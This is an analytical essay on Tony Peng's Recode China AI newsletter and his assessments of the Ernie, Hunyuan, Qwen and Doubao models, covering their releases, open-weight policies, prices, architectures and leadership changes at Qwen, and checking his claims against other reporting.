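# Tony Peng on the AI models of Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance

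## Tony Peng, his newsletter and how he judges models

Tony Peng writes Recode China AI, an English-language newsletter about Chinese AI companies and their models. Much of his reporting concerns four technology firms that were already large and rich before they built chatbots: Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine; Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat; Alibaba, an online retailer with a big cloud computing business; and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. All four released rivals to OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. They now compete with one another and with younger, smaller companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

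Peng used to work for Baidu, one of the companies whose models he now assesses. In a profile reproduced in Reletter's *Recode China AI*, a directory entry for his newsletter, he calls himself "ex-Baidu Global Head of Comms and a former AI reporter." That job is worth remembering wherever he praises or excuses Baidu, though his recent writing gives little sign of favour. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), a long survey of new Chinese models, spends half a sentence on Baidu's flagship. But it also names Baidu three times without mentioning that he worked there.

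Other writers on Chinese technology use him as a source. Gordon (2025) quoted him on ByteDance's business in *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S.*, a Fortune feature. *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*, from AI Proem, another newsletter on Chinese technology, relied on his account of the company's early AI work.

### What the newsletter publishes

Reletter lists Recode China AI as a weekly with 187 issues by the spring of 2026, but it has appeared less regularly than that. Peng's archive for the first half of 2025 has twelve issues, dated between 20 January and 17 June, with none in May. Most are essays on a single company or model, such as a June piece on how ByteDance built up its AI business. Others present Chinese executives' views in English. In January 2025 he translated the first public interview of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, originally published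 in May 2023. A week earlier he had presented the views of MiniMax's chief executive on why more users don't necessarily make for better models. He also published occasional news round-ups, and he writes about subjects other than models. StratNews Global's *China: AI Anxiety Reflects The Perils Of Breakneck Tech Growth* discussed his March 2026 issue on ordinary people's fear of falling behind.

In late March 2026, the four latest issues of Peng's newsletter were all essays. By 13 September he was also sending out a "China AI Weekly Digest", a list of short items under headings such as models, funding and policy. The items come from China AI Index, a news feed that tracked 297 stories that week, more than two thirds of them in Chinese. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) opens with a disclosure that an AI agent mostly compiled and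 drafted the text, which Peng then checked and edited. The October digest, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), opens with the same notice.

The digests are weak evidence of Peng's opinions, because a verdict in one may be a sentence that the software wrote and he let stand. The verdicts in his essays are his own. The October digest, for instance, includes the sensible remark that the advertised improvements in a new video model "still deserve hands-on testing", but outsiders can't tell whether the caution is Peng's. The digests are also less careful about claims. The lead item in the September digest presents as fact that DeepSeek's new model beat an OpenAI model and a Moonshot model on a coding test, but further down the page DeepSeek is only "claiming" that result. The digests are still a handy record of the firms' recent moves, with links to the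 original reports.

### Models, and the apps built on them

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data, that companies use to build chatbots and other products. The model consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, learned during training. A firm can keep the weights on its own servers and charge for access, or publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. A model with published weights is usually called "open-weight", though Peng often writes "open-source".

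Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a word fragment, and firms that sell access to models charge per million tokens. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells access to ByteDance's models this way.

A chatbot app is a consumer product. Besides a model, it has an interface, a search function, an advertising budget and perhaps a place inside an older product that people already open every day. The model may even come from another firm. When DeepSeek's R1 became a sensation in February 2025, Baidu launched a search feature that ran on both R1 and Baidu's own model, Ernie, according to Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI*.

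A company with a leading app can therefore still trail in models. ByteDance is the clearest case. Gordon put its Doubao app at 157 million monthly active users in late 2025, the most of any AI app in China, but judged in the same article that the country's most powerful language models usually came from DeepSeek, Alibaba or startups like Moonshot. Peng's contribution to the article was that ByteDance is "probably the only Chinese company" succeeding with both consumers and businesses. Alibaba has had the opposite problem. Developers around the world build on its Qwen models, but Peng wrote in Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) that its consumer app had failed to match Doubao.

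The names make this easy to lose sight of, since "Qwen" and "Doubao" each refer to an app and to a family of models.

| Company | Model family | Chatbot app | First ChatGPT-style release | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Ernie | Ernie Bot | March 2023 (Ernie Bot) | Some: Ernie 4.5 models, but not Ernie 5.0 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Yuanbao | 2023 (Hunyuan) | Some, including a speech model in September 2026 |
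| Alibaba | Qwen, at first Tongyi Qianwen | Qwen | 2023 (Tongyi Qianwen) | Nearly 400 models by January 2026, but not every flagship since |
| ByteDance | Doubao, also released under the name Seed; at first Skylark | Doubao | Mid-2023 (Skylark model); August 2023 (Doubao app) | Mainly sells access, through Volcano Engine |

The dates for the first three firms match those in the Chinese magazine Sixth Tone's review of 2023. Alibaba's research unit Tongyi Lab develops Qwen, and ByteDance's research unit Seed develops the models behind Doubao.

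The last column is the least stable, because these firms change their minds. Baidu kept its models closed until DeepSeek's success, then promised to open them from 30 June 2025, a step Fortune (2025) called a major strategic shift. Alibaba withheld Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026 but reversed itself with Qwen 3.8 Max, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog. In his February 2026 survey, Peng mistakenly counts Ernie 5.0 among the models that brought image understanding to open weights. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Ernie 5 as proprietary. Peng makes the same mistake with ByteDance's Seed2.0. These errors don't undermine his larger point that Chinese labs had started to train on text and images together, but his use of "open" for a particular model still needs checking.

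Three more terms come up often in his reviews. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which lowers the running cost. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time, or about 4 percent. A native multimodal model learns from text and images together from the start, while older designs added vision to a finished text model. Peng thinks native models reason noticeably better across text and images. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Peng estimates that agents can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary query, which is a large part of why he cares about price.

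### How he judges a model

Peng often starts from the technical report, the paper in which a company explains how it made a model. His treatment of GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, is typical. Z.ai trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some software tasks take much longer than others, so in the standard arrangement finished attempts sit idle while the slow ones run. Z.ai separated the attempts from the training and updated the model as soon as quick attempts came in. Slow attempts then came from an outdated version of the model, and Z.ai needed further algorithms to learn from them safely. Peng explains all this in a few paragraphs and praises the report for being readable. A general news story leaves out this kind of detail. Because a technical report is the developer's own account,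 it is better evidence of how a model works than of how good it is.

To judge quality, Peng relies on outside rankings, chiefly the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent testing firm's composite score on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). In a February 2026 survey, he used it to place Qwen3.5-Plus third among open-weight models, behind GLM-5 and Moonshot's K2.5. He still called Qwen3.5-Plus "the most ambitious" of the group because of its new design. He reports no tests of his own in that survey, so his ranking of models by strength is only as reliable as the index.

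Peng also reports prices. Alibaba charged 0.8 yuan, about 12 US cents, per million input tokens for Qwen3.5-Plus in mainland China. Peng attributes to Alibaba the claim that this was roughly one eighteenth of the cost of Google's Gemini 3 Pro for comparable performance. He also gives the price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers outside China buy access, as 40 cents. He doesn't recalculate the ratio, but at that price the advantage over Gemini shrinks from eighteenfold to about fivefold, which is still large.

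Peng's adoption figures need more care because they count different things. By January 2026, he reported, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and had made over 180,000 modified versions. One developer or automated system can account for many downloads, so the figure shows reach among programmers and can't be compared with the number of people who use an app. App figures also differ in what they count. Monthly active users are the people who opened an app at least once in a month, while a daily count leaves out everyone who skipped that day. The Star's *All-in on AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, gives Doubao more than 100 million daily users, which doesn't show a fall from the 157 million monthly users of a few months earlier. Peng sometimes makes comparisons without any user count. In the March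 2026 issue on Qwen, he says both that the Qwen app had closed some of the gap with Doubao and that it had failed to match it, but the only number he gives is the 3 billion yuan Alibaba spent on promotion over the Chinese New Year.

Many of the numbers in this field come from the companies themselves. The one-eighteenth ratio is Alibaba's. A ByteDance executive supplied the figure for how many tokens the company processes daily, which Gordon reported as more than 30 trillion in September 2025. MiniMax said that its M2.5 model completed 30 percent of all tasks in the company's daily operations and wrote 80 percent of its new code. Peng flagged the MiniMax figures as "a live claim about internal operations" and called the claim either the most confident or the most audacious statement of the season. He is less consistent about flagging the source of technical figures. He says that Qwen3.5-Plus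 produces text 8.6 times as fast as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Max on moderately long inputs, and 19 times as fast on very long ones, without saying who measured the speeds.

In the February and March 2026 issues, Peng judges Qwen on capability, cost, adoption and the state of the organisation behind it. He doesn't assess in either issue how Alibaba tested the model for safety, for instance whether it resists requests for dangerous help, though he may do so in other work.

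When Peng writes about a company rather than a model, he relays what the Chinese technology press has found and usually names the outlet. His March account of the resignation of Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, draws first on LatePost, which he calls one of China's most reliable technology outlets. He adds a little reporting of his own: "My source told me Lin hasn't left the company yet." He doesn't say who the source is or where that person works. He also recounts what Alibaba's executives told staff at an internal meeting, including an apology from the chief executive, but says only that the meeting was "disclosed". A reader can't tell whether the account came from LatePost, another outlet or Peng's own contact.

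Peng gives his opinions under the heading "My Two Cents", though not all of them appear there. In the March issue, he uses the section to argue that Qwen was not in trouble and that the reorganisation therefore needed another explanation. His boldest forecast in that issue, that Alibaba would "almost certainly invest less in open-source efforts", comes later, under a separate heading on what the departure means for China's open models.

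## Baidu's Ernie and Tencent's Hunyuan: early lead and late recovery

Baidu released its first Ernie model in 2019 and had reached version 3.0 by early 2023. Its chief executive, Robin Li, called that version "very localized" for the Chinese market. When ChatGPT set off a rush to build chatbots, Baidu was the first big Chinese technology company to present a rival.

### Ernie Bot's first year

Li unveiled Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023. He spoke for 30 minutes over slides and recorded video, and only selected users got access to the test version, as Feng and Pan reported in *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*. Microsoft and Google had also avoided live demonstrations of their chatbots. Baidu's Hong Kong shares nonetheless closed 6.36 percent lower, according to TechNode (2023), and Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor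 debut*, put the loss at $3 billion. The fall is poor evidence of the model's quality, since hardly anyone outside Baidu had been able to try it. The shares were still up nearly 24 percent for the year, and 650 companies had already signed up as partners with priority access.

In June, Li presented Ernie 3.5, which he said trained twice as fast as version 3.0, as Li Dan (2023) reported in *Robin Li*. Baidu opened the chatbot to the general public on 31 August. When the news agency AFP asked it about politically sensitive subjects, it gave state-approved answers or refused to answer, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023).

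In October Li introduced Ernie 4.0 and this time demonstrated the chatbot live, with spoken questions about buying property, some mathematics and a request for a martial arts novel. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the audience, "Ernie is not inferior in any respect to GPT-4," which was then OpenAI's best model. The demonstration couldn't support so broad a claim, because Baidu chose the questions. The Chinese outlet 36kr soon reported an internet user's informal comparison of the two models on memory, comprehension, logic and writing. GPT-4 won overall, though Ernie had notable strengths, according to a summary by ETO (2023), a tracker of Chinese technology news. One person's test is also weak evidence, but this tester wasn't selling a chatbot.

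Peng's author profile on Reletter gives no dates for his time at Baidu, so it does not show whether he helped publicise any of these launches.

### What DeepSeek changed

By early 2025 Baidu had lost its lead. Chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI had become more popular than Ernie Bot, and developers paid more attention to the open-weight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Baidu's slow decline became an emergency when DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

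Peng titled his issue of 27 February 2025 "China's ChatGPT Moment". In the subtitle, he wrote that a 20-month-old startup had reached 100 million downloads and forced China's technology giants to rethink. Baidu's and Tencent's actions that month support his view.

On 13 February, Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would become free. It made every tier free on 16 March, several weeks ahead of schedule, including access to X1, its new answer to R1. On the same day it released Ernie 4.5, which it said was better than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at generating text. Charging had become hard to justify because a paid chatbot needs a better model than the free ones, and Baidu no longer clearly had one. A year later, Recode China AI noted that most consumer chatbots in China were still free and that it remained unclear how companies would make money from AI.

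Baidu's second concession was on open weights. Li had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap" and argued that only closed models could cover their costs. But a closed model that trails a free one has little to offer developers. Peng reported the change in his issue of 16 February 2025, titled "ERNIE 4.5 Goes Open Source", though Baidu had only promised it by then. The company had yet to launch the model and didn't publish its weights until the end of June. According to Matt Li's *ERNIE AI Chatbot*, a review from the company Second Talent, the release included ten variants with up to 424 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use.

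The same issue of Peng's newsletter led with Apple, which needed local models for its AI features on iPhones in China, and named both Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's partners. Press reports in 2024 had linked Apple with Baidu, but by February 2025 Apple was struggling to get Baidu's model to work on its phones, according to the technology publication The Information (cited in Fortune, 2025). The Information also cited one person with direct knowledge who said Apple had started working with Alibaba. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed this in Dubai on 13 February, and Baidu's shares gave up a little of the gain they had made on the news of the free chatbot (Fortune, 2025). Baidu had gone from Apple's likely first choice to at best one of two partners, though Tsai's confirmation didn't rule out a smaller role for Baidu, so Peng may have been right to list both.

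Tencent had never led in chatbots, and its Yuanbao app trailed its rivals, but it owned WeChat. On 16 February 2025 it added DeepSeek's R1 to WeChat's AI search. So many people used the feature that it overloaded, and Tencent steered them to Yuanbao, according to Caixin Global (2025). The next day Tencent said that selected Yuanbao users could choose between DeepSeek's model and Tencent's own reasoning model, Hunyuan Thinker, according to Fortune (2025).

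Tencent backed the move with heavy advertising. Until mid-February, Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi ran two to three times as many advertisements as Yuanbao. Yuanbao's volume then rose by 345 percent from the month before, and on its busiest day Tencent ran more than 11,000 different advertisements for the app, according to figures from the research firm DataEye in Jiemian's *Riding the DeepSeek wave*. Because Tencent promoted the app so heavily at the same time, nobody can say how much of Yuanbao's growth came from DeepSeek's model and how much from the advertising.

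Tencent's decision to offer its customers R1, a model from its competitor DeepSeek, looks like an admission of defeat. AI Proem's *Tencent’s AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches* reports a warmer account from Tencent employees, who said that no money changed hands and that Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng made the decision themselves out of mutual admiration. That account comes from an event Tencent held for analysts, so it is bound to be flattering. Tencent may simply have wanted to keep its users, since R1's weights were public and it could offer a model people were asking for without paying DeepSeek.

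Tencent kept building its own models. On 27 February, Fortune (2025) reports, Tencent released Hunyuan Turbo S with test results that the company said were competitive with DeepSeek's V3.

### Ernie 5.0 and Peng's "open weights"

Baidu released its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, in November 2025. It had 2.4 trillion parameters, and Baidu said it matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting in language and perception, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. By then, Baidu had spent more than two years repeatedly launching models that it said matched or beat OpenAI's, while its position in the Chinese market weakened.

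In February 2026 Peng cited Ernie 5.0 as one sign that open-weight models had generally moved beyond text. Baidu did train it from scratch on text, images, video and audio together, but Peng was wrong to call it an open-weight model.

Baidu did have an open-weight model that could handle images, Ernie-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, but it further weakens Peng's example. *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* explained that Baidu had built it by attaching a vision component to an earlier text-only model, the older method that Peng said labs were leaving behind. Baidu's native multimodal model was closed, so neither model was both open and native. The case against counting ByteDance's Seed2.0, which Peng listed beside Baidu's native model, is weaker because it rests on ByteDance's general practice of selling access to its models instead of publishing them. Without Baidu and ByteDance, Peng still has Qwen3.5-Plus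 and K2.5. Two flagships from two leading labs are enough to show a change of direction, though not the general one he described.

In the same issue, Peng compared the market values of Baidu and Z.ai. Days after releasing GLM-5, Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 percent, and its shares rose more than 40 percent in a day. Peng wrote that Z.ai's market value was "now approaching Baidu", which had more than $18 billion in revenue in 2024. He gave neither company's market value, nor Z.ai's revenue, so readers can't tell how close the two valuations were. By his account, though, investors valued a young model company at nearly as much as Baidu, which owns a search engine, a cloud business and a chip unit, Kunlunxin, whose chips are among those Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to run on. They were betting on Z.ai's future growth, so its valuation could fall quickly.

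### Tencent rebuilds Hunyuan

Peng has written very little about Hunyuan. None of the twelve Recode China AI titles from the first half of 2025 or the four from early 2026 mentions Tencent or its models. His February 2026 survey of new Chinese releases also leaves out Tencent, though it is one of the country's richest technology companies.

That choice was defensible in early 2026, but it hadn't always been. In November 2024 Tencent published Hunyuan-Large, and Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 391* that the best open-weight model in the world might now be Chinese. He was relying on Tencent's own paper, in which the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 on a wide range of benchmarks. DeepSeek overtook Hunyuan-Large within months. Tencent's next big release, Hunyuan 2.0 in December 2025, had one version for reasoning and another for following instructions, and Tencent built it into Yuanbao straight away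 (TechNode, 2025).

That same month Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old researcher from OpenAI, joined Tencent. He became its chief AI scientist and now runs both the Hunyuan language models and the computing systems behind them, according to Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*. Tencent had long spread its AI research across half a dozen labs. In March 2026 it closed its oldest general AI group, the ten-year-old Tencent AI Lab, and moved it into Yao's team, according to LabIndex's *Tencent*.

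The first result was a preview of Hy3 in April 2026 (Tencent had shortened the Hunyuan name). Bloomberg's *Tencent unveils AI model in high-stakes test for OpenAI hire* described it as a big advance in reasoning and coding. Tencent called it the most powerful model it had made, but its earlier models had not been especially strong. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them for each token, so Yao's team began by making the model smaller than Hunyuan 2.0. The model grew again with Hy4, which Tencent previewed in August.

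| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used for each token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion | 13% |
| Hunyuan 2.0 | December 2025 | 406 billion | 32 billion | 8% |
| Hy3 preview | April 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 7% |
| Hy4 preview | August 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6% |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | November 2026 | 280 billion | 14 billion | 5% |

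In February 2026, Peng argued that each new generation of Chinese mixture-of-experts models was using a smaller share of its parameters. He did not mention Baidu or Tencent, but the last column supports his claim. Tencent's share has halved in two years, and Baidu's newest model uses an even smaller share.

Han Hu, who joined from Microsoft's research lab in early 2025 and led Hunyuan's work on understanding images, has reportedly resigned. Another former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, will take over. Cheng suggests in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* that the team may turn to models that learn to predict how a physical scene will change.

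### Where the two stood in late 2026

Both companies released their newest models in November 2026, and both published the weights.

Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Base with its weights on 6 November. It had already made this shift with Ernie 4.5 seventeen months earlier, then reversed it with Ernie 5.0, so ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) overstates the novelty when it calls the release a decisive pivot. The new model is only about an eighth of the size of Ernie 5.0, so publishing it doesn't commit Baidu to publishing its largest models. Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the 28.5 trillion Peng gave for GLM-5. To handle long documents, the model compresses earlier text instead of keeping all of it in memory. This is one of several "sparse attention" methods, which Peng had identified as a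 trend in February.

A base model has learned to continue a text, but it needs further training before it is much use as an assistant. Baidu offered a version with that training, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, to paying developers on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). The next day, at Baidu's annual conference, Li described a more modest programme than matching GPT-4 in every respect. He said that the company would keep investing in more advanced foundation models while also tuning models for particular uses. The two models he launched that day were tuned in this way, one for fast reasoning and one for reading facial micro-expressions, as Yicai's *百度推出两款文心应用模型* (2026) reported.

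Tencent (2026) ranked the finished Hy4 among the world's leading open-source models when it launched the model on 4 November. Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reported that the finished model, which can interpret images and operate a computer, did better than the August preview in an independent evaluation. This is better evidence than a company's own benchmark table and suggests that Yao's team is still making progress, but it doesn't show how Hy4 compares with the best models from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

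Outsiders can now test both companies' models for themselves. Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November, as promised, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Baidu published the weights of Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview four days later, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Developers can therefore run the Ernie model on their own machines without paying Baidu for access.

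## Alibaba's Qwen: open models under commercial pressure

Alibaba began publishing model weights almost two years before Baidu. It launched Tongyi Qianwen as a closed model in April 2023. That August its cloud unit released two small models, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, free to researchers and to businesses with fewer than 100 million monthly users. TechNode called Alibaba the first Chinese technology giant to do so.

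Peng wrote in the March 2026 issue of Recode China AI that Qwen "started as a side project" alongside the closed Tongyi Qianwen, broke through from late 2023 and became arguably Alibaba's most valuable AI asset, along with its cloud and chips. The 2023 release partly supports this account, because the two open models were smaller versions of Tongyi Qianwen. But Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, publicly explained its purpose, so the project had a senior sponsor from the beginning.

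Qwen didn't have much support elsewhere in Alibaba. Some teams were so unimpressed with it that they kept using Meta's Llama well into 2024, employees told The Information.

Late in 2024 Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model that Alibaba Cloud described as experimental. It sometimes got stuck in loops or switched languages unexpectedly, according to The Decoder. Qwen2.5-Max followed in January 2025, and Peng called it "Alibaba's Most Powerful AI Model" in the title of his 2 February issue. Alibaba kept that model closed, as it did every later Max model until August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. So Alibaba was already keeping some of its strongest models closed more than a year before Peng began to worry about its commitment to openness.

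### Qwen3.5-Plus: ambitious, but third

Alibaba did publish the weights of Qwen3.5-Plus in February 2026. Peng thought the model was very ambitious because Alibaba had changed a lot at once. The company had previously kept separate model families for text (Qwen) and images (Qwen-VL), but now trained one model on both. It also changed how the model handles long texts.

A standard language model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, a step called attention. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work. Some layers of Qwen3.5-Plus instead use Gated DeltaNet, a method that keeps a running record of the text in a fixed-size memory. The layer updates only part of that memory as each token arrives, so the work per token stays the same however long the text becomes. But a fixed-size memory loses detail, so Alibaba placed ordinary attention layers between these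 layers, which can still look up an exact name or number from much earlier.

Peng reported speed gains of 8.6-fold with 32,000 tokens of context and 19-fold with 256,000. This pattern fits the design, since a method that saves work on long texts should help more as the text gets longer. But the figures don't show how much of the gain came from attention, because Alibaba had also made the mixture of experts sparser and trained the model to predict several tokens at a time.

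Peng described the model's sparsity as "extreme", but by share of parameters Moonshot's K2.5 was sparser still.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Used for each token | Share used | Place among open-weight models, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 1 |
| K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 1,040 billion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% | 3 |

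Qwen3.5-Plus used the fewest parameters per token in absolute terms, less than half as many as GLM-5, and the absolute number matters more for the cost of running a model.

The two models ahead of it had less unusual designs. Z.ai took several parts of GLM-5's architecture from DeepSeek and, in Peng's view, distinguished itself in the later stages of training. Moonshot built K2.5 on its existing K2 model. The main new feature was Agent Swarm, a system in which one model learns to split up a job and hand the parts to copies that work in parallel. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and left the copies unchanged, because it is hard to tell which model in a changing group was responsible for a success. Agent Swarm cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5.

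Peng's fourth pick, MiniMax's M2.5, was a smaller update aimed at office work. It won about 59 percent of head-to-head comparisons with similar models on productivity tasks.

The field included more companies than these four. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, surveyed ten new open-weight designs from January and February, including one from Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate.

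### What a job costs

Peng gave the price of Qwen3.5-Plus as 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 4.8 yuan per million output tokens on Alibaba Cloud in mainland China, and $0.40 and $2.40 on OpenRouter. At those prices, an agent that read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million would cost 12.8 yuan, or a little under $2, on Alibaba Cloud and $6.40 on OpenRouter. A developer outside China who used OpenRouter would pay more than three times the mainland price.

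Alibaba's top models cost more. At list prices, the same job would cost $26 on Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026, and $19.50 on Qwen4-Max, its successor, released in November.

Prices per token can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they need. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that the model used more tokens than its rivals, which raised its average cost per benchmark task to $1.13, against $0.86 for Moonshot's higher-scoring Kimi K3. Peng's February issue compared models only by price per token, although he stressed there that agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Alibaba seems to have recognised the problem, and said that Qwen4-Max cut the average cost of a task from $4.43 to $1.67 on an internal test.

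### Three patterns and a three-month gap

Peng concluded from the February releases that models were becoming sparser, that open-weight models were learning from images as well as text, and that labs were training them to work as agents.

The case for sparsity was strong. The new models used fewer parameters per token and also did less computation for attention. GLM-5 used a technique from DeepSeek that selects which earlier tokens to attend to, which reduced the computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

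His claim about images has held up less well. It already relied on closed models such as Baidu's Ernie 5.0, and in August Alibaba added another case that fits it poorly. Qwen3.8-Max understands images and video through Alibaba's cloud, but the version that developers can download handles only text. A lab can train a model on images from the start and still offer that ability only to paying customers.

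The evidence on agents has grown stronger since Peng wrote in February, when he relied largely on the labs' own reports. His main point was that nearly all the labs had rebuilt their reinforcement learning for long tasks. By August, Qwen3.8-Max had the best score of any model on an independent test that simulates customers' banking requests, though it completed only 51.3 percent of them.

The subtitle of the February issue made the larger claim that Chinese labs "stay within three months of top U.S. models". Peng didn't explain how he got the figure. Most available estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with U.S. ones, because Chinese labs make most of the best open-weight models, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3.7-Max.

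The research group Epoch AI once estimated the average gap at three months on its index of general capability, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can complete.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are secret. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Peng's figure of three months was therefore slightly optimistic by the public benchmarks and very optimistic by the private ones.

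### Why Lin Junyang left

Lin Junyang, Qwen's 32-year-old technical lead, resigned in early March 2026, just after his team released a set of small Qwen3.5 models. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant), left at the same time. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen's coding models, had gone to Meta in January. Chinese media agree on these departures but give different reasons for Lin's.

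The reports Peng relayed were mainly about a reorganisation of Lin's group, which had worked like a startup inside Alibaba and handled every stage of building a model. Alibaba was splitting that work among separate teams for pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal models, which would have left Lin with less to manage. It had also hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind to run post-training and report directly to Zhou Jingren. Lin had expanded into voice, image generation and robotics, where other Alibaba teams were already working.

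After Lin resigned, Zhou Jingren admitted at an internal meeting that computing resources had been tight. Alibaba's head of human resources ruled out bringing Lin back at any cost.

In *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, an exclusive for the business news service Yicai, Lu (2026) put more weight on rivalry. A source close to the Qwen team said that Alibaba had set Lin against Steven Hoi, a former professor who had joined in 2025, in what Chinese internet companies call a "racehorse" contest, in which several teams work on the same important problem at once. Hoi's results reportedly disappointed, while Lin's team delivered Qwen3.5. The source expected Zhou Hao to compete next. This account explains why a manager might leave after a success, but it comes from one anonymous source.

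Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) is closer to Peng's account. According to a summary published with the article, Lin wanted to keep pre-training and post-training together and to give his team more control over its computing infrastructure. The summary, which Caixin labels as AI-generated, twice gives the wrong year for the resignation, so its other details may also be unreliable.

The accounts can all be true, because a reorganisation that divides one leader's job creates rivals of equal rank who compete for the same computers.

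Peng didn't think Qwen was in trouble, so he concluded that Alibaba must have changed what it wanted from the team. He guessed that the old targets were downloads and the number of modified versions, and that the new ones were sales to businesses and success in consumer apps. He also inferred that Lin would have had fewer chips, because he would have led a smaller group and because the Qwen app needed computing power to serve its users.

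This argument has a weak step, because Qwen's fall to third place might well have been reason enough for Alibaba to reorganise the team. Peng had earlier listed the model's slipping position against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai as a source of pressure.

But there is good evidence that Alibaba wanted more revenue from Qwen. Lu noted that Qwen had more than a billion downloads but was not among the top five models on OpenRouter in the third week of February. Two weeks after Lin left, Alibaba combined its model research, its Qwen app and its chip division into one unit, Alibaba Token Hub, under chief executive Eddie Wu. The target was $100 billion in revenue over five years, according to Xu (2026), in *"Death" of Qwen and the "Hundred Claws War"*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnected.

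Lin's exit may not have threatened Qwen's openness. Peng called him the face of China's open-source AI movement, but according to Caixin's summary, insiders said that Zhou Jingren, who was staying, had set the open-source strategy. That fits Zhou's role in the 2023 release. If the insiders were right, Alibaba's need for revenue was a much better guide to future releases than Lin's resignation.

### The forecast on openness

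Peng predicted that Alibaba would invest less in open models but not abandon them immediately. He expected this to affect other Chinese labs, because Alibaba set the tone for them. He thought DeepSeek was the strongest check on a general retreat from open models, since a closed model from a weaker lab "means nothing when DeepSeek is giving it away".

Others disagreed about whether Qwen would stay open. Wu told staff on 5 March that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy. A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that Alibaba expects models to become basic infrastructure and plans to make its money from computing power, so free models serve as advertising. But Xu noticed that Alibaba's March earnings report mentioned open source only once, in a remark about past downloads, and declared that Qwen "as we know it, is dead".

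Alibaba's releases since then have followed neither prediction neatly.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, but text only |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

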